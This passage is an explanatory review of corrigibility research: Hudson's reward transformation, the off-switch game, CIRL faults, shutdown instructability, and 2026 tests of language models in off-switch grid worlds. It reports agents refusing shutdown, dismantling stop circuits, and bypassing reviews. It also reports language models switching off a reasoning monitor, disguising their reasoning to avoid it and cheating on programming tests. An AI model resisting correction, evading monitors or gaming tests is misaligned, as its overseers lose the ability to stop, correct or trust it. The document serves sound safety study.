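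**Deliberate self-modification.** The same timing removes an agent's reason to tamper with its own reward. In Everitt and colleagues' chess example, the transformed reward is 1.5 + δ for submitting the command that replaces the agent's utility function and 6 + δ for playing on, because the program scores both actions by the original goal before the command runs. This works even if training has gone slightly wrong and the agent values the reward signal itself. The theorem requires only that the agent also evaluates the mistaken goal one step ahead, and that this goal matches the intended one as long as nothing has changed the agent's goal.

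**Agents that the agent creates.** The basic transformation doesn't stop the robot from building a helper that resists correction. Hudson's extension lets the robot refuse corrections on behalf of its helpers too, so a helper that accepts corrections no longer looks less useful because people might correct it. The extension also subtracts a penalty if the robot creates a helper that resists correction or would create others that do. This penalty is larger than the gap between the best and worst predictions. If a resistant helper would be worth 10 and an obedient one 9, perhaps because the obedient one costs more to train, the penalty leads the robot to build the obedient one.

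This result also guarantees no loss of performance, but only as measured by a goal that already includes the penalty, so the lost point doesn't count. The result assumes a known list of the actions that create resistant agents. Hudson has no general definition of creating an agent, and suggests that for now the list could contain actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

### Harm that a correction itself causes

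The prediction assumes that the agent refuses the correction, so it leaves out the consequences of accepting. Like Holtman's agent, an agent with Hudson's reward would therefore not maintain equipment that is useful only under a new goal.

The robot would also overlook damage caused by stopping. Suppose route 1 includes a ramp where a stopped robot rolls back and ruins its motor. Route 1 still scores 48 + δ, because the robot never stops in the prediction. Hudson suggests that designers can use the original goal to ensure that a shutdown does no harm. But they would have to penalise driving on the ramp, because a penalty for rolling back would never enter the calculation.

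### Tests in two grid worlds

Hudson's first experiment extends the off-switch world of Leike and colleagues. The agent has to pass two tiles on its way to a goal worth 32, and each tile shuts it down with 90% probability. Only one tile is a designated channel, and the agent can refuse its signal. Each tile has a button that disables it. The agent is meant to disable the undesignated tile and accept a shutdown from the designated one.

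All the agents were actor-critic networks, in which an actor picks actions and a critic predicts reward. Hudson compared five kinds of training, with 64 runs of each. The table gives the share of runs with each result when both tiles were active. A run can count in more than one column.

| Training | Accepts shutdown | Refuses shutdown | Disables the designated tile | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
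| Standard | 6% | 78% | 11% | 88% |
| Reward of 2 for each designated shutdown | 6% | 78% | 11% | 86% |
| Reward of 128 for each designated shutdown | 9% | 75% | 11% | 86% |
| No way to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% | 48% |
| Corrigibility transformation (δ = 8) | 89% | 0% | 3% | 11% |

Because the tile sends its signal only 90% of the time, the transformed agents accepted nearly every request. When the designated tile was off, they reached the goal in every run. The agents that couldn't refuse often headed for the button instead of the goal.

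Most agents in the row with a reward of 128 refused shutdown, even though that reward favoured it far more than the goal. All the agents had practised refusing in an initial phase of training, and 1,024 further episodes didn't change this behaviour in most of these agents. The transformation adds its bonus at every step, not just when a shutdown happens, which probably makes learning easier. So the experiment shows that agents can learn the intended behaviour quickly, but it is weaker evidence of what the rival rewards would lead to after longer training.

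In the second experiment, an agent collects ripe and unripe fruit, worth 1 each. If it picks an unripe fruit that someone is supervising, it receives a correction 90% of the time. If it accepts the correction, a new policy that picks only ripe fruit takes over. Hudson trained 32 agents of each kind and tested each in 1,024 random layouts.

With fruit on 60% of the squares, the standard agents took 7.8 supervised fruits per test and refused nearly all corrections. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to stay away from supervised fruit and took only 0.33. They collected fewer pieces of ripe fruit, 5.4 instead of 8.1. The transformed agents didn't avoid supervised fruit, and accepted a correction in 98% of tests. Agents given a reward of 64 for each accepted correction did almost as well, at 96%, but their rate fell to 74% when fruit was scarce, while the transformed agents' rate was still 95%.

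### A test on language models

Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in their instructions, without training them on it. The models worked on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. A monitor read their reasoning, and the models were told that they would be shut down if it caught them planning to cheat. When they had the option to switch the monitor off, they did so in 73% of tasks with the ordinary goal of passing the tests and in 1% with the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

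The models still cheated on about 92% of the tasks, which is consistent with the method, because it changes how an agent responds to correction but not its original goal. However, the instructions for the transformed goal explicitly told the models not to switch off the monitor, so the result may show little more than that they followed this instruction. Hudson expects training on the transformed reward to have a more robust effect, but hasn't tested this on language models.

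### How this differs from safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong's Q-learner leaves its off switch alone because its Q-values omit what it loses by being stopped. Hudson's agent can predict that loss accurately and still leave the switch alone, because the loss doesn't affect its reward. Hudson objects that the older method works only if the state leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. That overstates the restriction, since a Q-learner's state may include the operator. But the older method doesn't suit agents that predict overrides as events in the world, the kind Hudson's method is meant for.

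In a public exchange about an earlier version, a reader described the procedure as learning the value of each action without shutdowns, adding δ for accepting shutdown, and then picking the action with the highest value at each step. The reader objected that an agent has to run for a long time with the power to refuse before it can learn those values, which seems feasible only in a simulation. Hudson replied that a pretrained model with good knowledge of the world would need much less of this, and that dangers during training aren't specific to the method. This seems fair, but the agent must still sometimes keep going when people tell it to stop in order to learn those values.

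The reader also asked how the method could work for learners that adjust a policy directly, as most large systems now do. Hudson proposed sampling several actions, scoring each with the critic, and shifting the policy towards those that score above average. The paper includes an algorithm for this.

Here too, whether the agent notices damage depends on which action the program logs, because the algorithm values the next state by averaging over fresh actions drawn from the agent's own policy, as Virtual Sarsa does. Hudson's program logs the action the agent chose, which is why route 2 is worth 24. If it logged "halt" for each stall instead, the critic would value route 2 at 49. The transformation therefore removes corrections from the agent's calculation but relies on the critic to include damage.

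### Blocking a correction for free

With the transformation, the agent gains nothing by giving up reward to protect itself from corrections. If it can block them without losing reward, it has no reason to avoid blocking them, so Hudson advises designers to ensure that disrupting the correction channel lowers the agent's reward at least slightly.

A slight disadvantage to disrupting the channel won't deter an agent if the disruption also brings a benefit. The robot that could save 1 by using a component from its stop circuit would still dismantle the circuit, and it would still receive the bonus because it remains willing to accept corrections that can no longer reach it. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may block a shutdown as a side effect, and points to research on agents that avoid large or irreversible changes. Such methods would have to supplement the transformation, which by itself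 gives the agent no reason to keep the channel open.

### Predicting what refusal would bring

The critic's accuracy doesn't affect the choice between accepting and refusing, because both options use the same prediction, but it does affect the choice of route. Route 1 beats route 3 by only 2, so if the critic undervalues route 1 by more than 2, the robot disables the button.

An error of this kind can arise when refusing doesn't always work. Suppose a fraction e of the stops the robot refuses halt it anyway. The critic then correctly learns that route 1 with refusal is worth 48 − 25e, which is less than 46 once e exceeds 0.08. An emergency stop that overrides the robot's refusal more than 8% of the time would bring back the incentive to disable the button. The designers could avoid this by having the critic predict what would happen if the refusal succeeded.

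The critic also needs examples of refusal, which become rare once the agent has learned to accept. Hudson offers two remedies. When no correction arrives, refusing and accepting have the same result, so the critic can learn about both from the same step. The program can also let some acceptances fail during training, so the agent sees what happens when a correction has no effect. Orseau and Armstrong's stop button has to fail occasionally for a similar reason.

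A further problem is that a critic trained for accuracy can become more accurate by undervaluing actions with uncertain results, which steers the agent towards actions that are easy to predict. Hudson proposes training two critics that compete to be more accurate, which removes the advantage of steering.

### Looking only one step ahead

All the theorems assume an agent that ignores later rewards, but setting the discount factor to 0 may not produce one. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) tests this with a game in which one action, "defect", always raises the reward at the current step and lowers it at the next. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should always defect, but the paper reports that making learners do so is harder than it seems.

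Hudson argues that looking one step ahead is a reasonable default, since a network needs some training signal to acquire long-term goals. This is plausible for a network trained from scratch on the transformed reward, but less convincing for a language model that has already learned to carry out long tasks. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that a goal given in a prompt is only one influence on what a model does, and that training can produce a system that seems to pursue the right goal but doesn't outside the situations its developers tested.

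An agent that looks only one step ahead might still protect its future. The theory assumes that it considers only what its action causes, but on some theories of rational choice, an agent also considers what its action reveals about the choices of similar agents. Conitzer describes how, on such a theory, an AI that wanted to be shut down might first help other AIs shut down, because its choice would be evidence that they would help it too. By the same reasoning, a one-step agent could sacrifice a little now to leave its next self in a good position, taking this as evidence that its previous self did the same. Resisting a shutdown could be one such sacrifice. Hudson expects ordinary training to favour agents that consider only what they cause, though nobody has shown how to guarantee this.

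The transformed reward is always higher for accepting a correction than for refusing it, so training should reinforce acceptance even if the agent isn't maximising anything.

### Who controls the channel

The formal definition depends on whether a correction came through a designated channel, not on whether the correction was good. The robot would accept any goal from a thief who had the right password, and it would resist an owner who had lost the password as it would anyone else without it. In the first grid world, the intended behaviour included disabling the undesignated tile.

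Hudson warns that people could use corrections to turn a broadly beneficial AI towards narrow private interests. Hudson calls for care over which channels to designate, who may use them and which changes they may make, and mentions voluntary commitments, regulation and oversight bodies as possible safeguards. Legitimate operators can fail too. Conitzer notes that shutdown on request works well only if people can judge when an AI should be shut down, and then shut it down despite losing its benefits.

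*The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that regulators can't rely on an agent's design to make it stop, and should require outside limits on what it can do. Hudson's theorems suggest that a design could in principle remove the incentive to resist, but they assume a working channel. The robot that took apart its stop circuit for a component shows why something outside the agent would still have to protect that channel.

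## Can an agent tell a correction from damage by what it means?

The robot that took apart its stop circuit did so because the circuit was worth nothing to it. Designers can remove an agent's reason to resist correction by giving it a credit or by leaving stops out of its reward, but neither method gives the agent a reason to want correction. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists another approach, in which the agent is uncertain about its reward function and learns about it from people. For such an agent, a shutdown is evidence that it was about to do something people don't want. A burnt-out motor is not, so the agent might treat the two differently without ignoring either.

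### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with one robot, one person and one possible action. The robot aims to maximise the person's utility, but it isn't sure what the action is worth to her. It can act at once, which bypasses its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

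Suppose the robot believes the action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The person knows the true value and presses the switch only if it is −20. For comparison, suppose nobody is watching, but the robot's motor breaks down 20% of the time before it can act.

| Situation | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The robot acts and nothing can stop it | 0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · (−20) | 4 |
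| The robot waits for the informed person | 0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · 0 | 8 |
| The robot acts, but its motor may break down | 0.8 · 4 + 0.2 · 0 | 3.2 |

The person and the fault each stop the robot a fifth of the time. But the switch raises the expected value by 4 and the fault lowers it by 0.8, so the robot would give up as much as 4 of expected value to keep the switch and as much as 0.8 to avoid the fault.

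It is valuable for the person to be able to stop the robot because she does so exactly when the action is bad. If U is the value of the action, waiting for a rational, informed person to decide is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is never less than the value of acting or of switching off, and it is more than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. If she pressed the switch at random, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare to lightning, waiting would never be worth more than the better of the other two choices.

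The same reasoning applies to the robot with three routes. Suppose it isn't sure whether its owners want the crate delivered, and thinks delivery is equally likely to be worth 50 or −20. The people on route 1 know which value is correct, and stop the robot if the delivery is unwanted. The acid on route 2 still stops it at random half the time, and route 3 still disables the stop button.

| Route | Calculation | Value |
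|---|---|---|
| 1 (people) | ½ · 50 − 2 | 23 |
| 2 (acid) | ½ · (½ · 50 − ½ · 20) − 1 | 6.5 |
| 3 (disables button) | ½ · 50 − ½ · 20 − 4 | 11 |

The robot takes route 1, as its owners want, and keeps its stop circuit. Dismantling the circuit would save 1, but then nobody could stop the unwanted deliveries, and route 1 would be worth only 15 − 2 + 1 = 14.

The robot treats people and acid differently because its designers gave it a model in which people know what a delivery is worth and act on that knowledge. This is consistent with the earlier result that an agent can't tell from a log of states, actions and rewards which hazard to ignore.

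### How deference fades

The robot's reason to wait depends on its uncertainty. Suppose its belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the person lets an action of value U go ahead, and C the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

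σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C),

where π′ is the rate at which π rises with U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person's decisions had nothing to do with U, so a random fault has only this term. The first term is the value of the information in her decision, and it shrinks to nothing as the robot becomes certain. A certain robot therefore treats a person who sometimes makes mistakes much as it treats lightning.

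Suppose the action is again worth either 10 or −20, and the person stops every bad action but also, by mistake, 5% of the good ones. If the robot thinks the action is bad with probability q, waiting loses an expected 0.5 · (1 − q) from good actions stopped by mistake and avoids an expected loss of 20q from bad ones. The robot waits only if q is above about 0.024, so it would bypass the switch if it were 98% sure the action was good.

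Sometimes an agent shouldn't let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident car could treat a competent adult the same way. Designers could deliberately keep the agent unsure, but it produces the most value on average when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty loses more value the more actions the agent can choose from.

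A robot with another way to learn what people want may also bypass the switch. Suppose the person mistakenly stops a fifth of the good actions, so waiting is worth 0.8 · 0.8 · 10 = 6.4. If the robot can disable the switch, give up 1 to find out whether the action is good, and act only if it is, it gets 8 − 1 = 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the person's decision is the only source of information.

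Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that the original analysis treats the person as an irrational player and calculates the robot's best action under unrealistic assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's errors. They instead analyse the person as a full player in the game.

### A robot with the wrong model

A more serious problem is a mistake in what the robot believes people might want. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. A person knows which value is correct and gives the robot orders. In 10% of cases, a programmer has put a wrong sign in the reward function, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot takes the risky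 action whatever the person orders.

In 5% of all cases, the robot has this fault and the risky action is really worth −50, which lowers the expected result by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so the expected result is negative whatever the person does. Letting her command the robot to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey.

If the program always obeys the shutdown command, whatever the robot believes, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This earns 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can avoid the place where it would receive the command, the loss of 2.5 comes back.

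Testing the robot's model before giving it autonomy may not reveal the fault. In one proposal, the robot follows orders for a while and gains autonomy only if its model predicts them accurately. Carey points out that a program might fail to distinguish two actions, such as shutting down and something harmful. It would then record every order as the same action, predict the orders perfectly, and carry out the harmful action once it had autonomy.

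Carey therefore wants a shutdown module small enough for engineers to verify, and an agent with a small incentive to keep it even when much of the rest of its program is wrong. The off-switch game provides such an incentive only if the robot's beliefs about people are roughly right. Hudson similarly objects that the game assumes an agent already trying to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to build.

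*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes putting safety ahead of such beliefs. It proves that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can't meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment where the agent can switch itself off, rewrite its reward or cause a catastrophe. It suggests using several reward functions in strict order of priority, with the task reward last. A robot built this way would reject route 3 before comparing the routes' task rewards, provided that one of the higher functions counted disabling the button as a violation.

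### When the person knows less

Even a robot with the right values and a rational overseer may have good reason to bypass its off switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an assistant that deletes files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

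| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (fails harmlessly) | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. No other pair of policies does as well.

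Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything it knows, and need never defer if it knows everything the user knows. Between these extremes, giving the user more information or the assistant less can backfire and make the assistant defer less often. Letting them exchange a limited number of messages can have the same effect. A warehouse robot probably falls between the extremes, since it knows more about its motor than its owners do and they know more about what the deliveries are for. The results also assume that asking carries no penalty. With a penalty of 1 in the first example, the robot would wait only if it put the probability that the action was bad above 0.05, even if the person never made mistakes.

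### More than obeying

The robot's deference therefore depends on what the person knows, which the robot may be able to influence. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, include this in their definition of "shutdown instructability", a variant of corrigibility with three parts:

- **Obedience** means that the agent shuts down when the person asks.
- **Vigilance** means that the person is well enough informed to ask whenever a shutdown would be beneficial.
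- **Caution** means that shutting down doesn't itself cause harm.

A robot that hides an acid leak from its owners can obey every command and still fail the vigilance condition, because the owners don't know that they should stop it. A robot that obeys a command on a ramp, then rolls back and ruins its motor, fails the caution condition. So an agent that meets all three conditions has to pay attention to some kinds of damage to be correctable. Carey and Everitt add that, ideally, a shut-down agent also stops influencing the world and hands control back responsibly.

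They compare shutdown instructability with "shutdown alignment", which needs less human oversight but protects people's autonomy less well. They also give an algorithm that guarantees shutdown instructability, but the agent has to understand caution, vigilance and shutdown. Unlike obedience, which can be defined without reference to human values, caution and vigilance depend on the person's true utility function. An agent with Carey's sign error could therefore misjudge both, and could be most confident that its overseers need no warning in the cases where a warning is most needed.

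### Language models in the gridworlds

Language models learn from human writing about buttons, operators and broken machines, so they might be able to tell a correction from damage without a purpose-built model of people. Two 2026 studies placed such models in Leike and colleagues' off-switch and whisky worlds.

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models wrote out a complete plan of moves for each episode. They had three rounds of three episodes, and Gallego repeated the procedure three times. In one set-up, the models got only a description of the grid and an instruction to reach the target efficiently. In another, they also saw their rewards and rewrote their own instructions after each round. A third added a warning whenever they stepped on the button or the whisky.

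Çağatan and Zhao tested four models for 100 episodes each, with at most 50 steps per episode. The models chose one move at a time. They saw the grid, their last few moves and a list of the four possible moves, but no description of the goal or the rewards.

| Model | Feedback | Off-switch world | Whisky world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 38, presses the button | −4, drinks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Rewards | 38, presses the button | 44, avoids it |
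| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Rewards and warnings | 42, leaves the button alone | 44, avoids it |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 14, mostly leaves the button alone | −4, drinks |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Rewards | 14, leaves the button alone | 44, avoids it |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Rewards and warnings | 14, leaves the button alone | 44, avoids it |
| GPT-4.1-mini | None | −45.92, rarely reaches the goal | 43.81, mostly avoids it |
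| GPT-5-mini | None | −17.77, often misses the goal | 47.87, often drinks |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | None | 30.41, probably leaves the button alone | 45.06, sometimes drinks |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | None | 41.27, leaves the button alone | 44.17, mostly avoids it |

Gallego's scores are medians over the three repetitions, and Çağatan and Zhao's are means. Some of the behaviour in the table is inferred from the scores. Gemini's 14, for example, is what an agent would average if it scored 42 in one episode and interruptions reduced the other two to 0. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 30.41 in uninterrupted episodes but −8.92 over all episodes. That gap fits an agent that froze about half the time, whereas one that reliably pressed the button would have had almost no gap.

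The whisky scores in the second study are misleading. The best possible score without drinking is 44, which is 50 for the goal minus six steps. An agent that drinks gains 5 points, and if it then walks straight to the goal it needs only four steps and scores 51. GPT-5-mini averaged 47.87, so it must have drunk in at least 55% of its episodes, although Çağatan and Zhao describe this world as nearly solved by all four models. The drink seems to have done GPT-5-mini little harm. In Gallego's version, where the drink randomises 90% of later moves, models that drank averaged a reward of about 1, or −4 once Gallego subtracted the points for the drink. The difference may be that Leike and colleagues' whisky raises an exploration rate inside the agent's program, a setting that language models don't have. If so, the second study's test included no damage to avoid.

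With rewards as its only feedback, Claude pressed the button and avoided the whisky, as Sarsa did in Langlois and Everitt's 2021 study. However, Claude probably didn't learn from its rewards to press the button. In one run it pressed the button in every uninterrupted episode, yet interruptions still ended all three episodes of the second round, with no press recorded. Pressing the button took four extra steps and apparently gave no protection, so Claude more likely pressed it because of what it had read about it.

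Claude behaved correctly in both worlds when it received warnings. It was warned when it pressed the button but not when it was interrupted, which gave it a label that a log of rewards lacks. Random false warnings on half of all harmless steps didn't change its final behaviour in either world, but Gallego didn't test the effect of missing warnings.

Claude passed both tests by learning which squares to avoid, though Gallego regards the rules it wrote for itself as correct safety reasoning. In the off-switch world, Claude wrote that the button was "a dangerous hazard" and that the interruption tile was safe. Following this rule leads to the right route, but the rule doesn't mention that someone might want to stop the agent. Claude's rule for the whisky was likewise to treat the flask as a wall. These rules wouldn't help it with a different kind of off switch.

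### What the wording leaves out

Both studies deliberately left safety out of their descriptions. Çağatan and Zhao did so to keep models from recognising the benchmark and repeating the approved answer. But a model that sees only the letters I, B and W can make little use of what it knows about interruptions, buttons and whisky. This is why Qwen3-235B-Thinking mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect. In another of their grid worlds, a boat race, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its score on the intended goal from −9.06 to 21.96.

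Gallego's descriptions explained how the grid works, because with shorter ones the models couldn't think of other routes or use the warnings. Gallego still described the whisky as an "item" worth 5 points and didn't mention that it would randomise the agent's moves. A model that drinks it on the first attempt therefore doesn't know about the danger, so its choice doesn't show that it is indifferent to being harmed.

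Gallego also wrote versions of the tests about ordinary office software, in which the names have their usual meanings. In one, the agent deploys code and can bypass a review that may halt the deployment. In another, it can install a coding plugin that earns 5 points but corrupts most of its later actions. Without feedback, both models bypassed the review and installed the plugin in all five episodes of the final round. With rewards alone, both stopped installing the plugin. Claude also stopped bypassing the review, but Gemini usually still bypassed it. With warnings, both models avoided both actions.

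So knowing what a review is for didn't lead the models to respect it. In Hudson's experiment, language models also sometimes disguised their reasoning to keep a monitor from catching them and having them shut down. A model can use its understanding of a correction to avoid it.

Neither study compares a correction with damage that has the same effect. A more direct test would use two squares that stop the agent equally often, one because an operator presses a button and the other because of a fault, and then swap them. The description would have to identify the cause at each square without indicating how the agent should respond. A model that relied on the meaning of the events would accept the operator's stops and avoid the fault in both arrangements.
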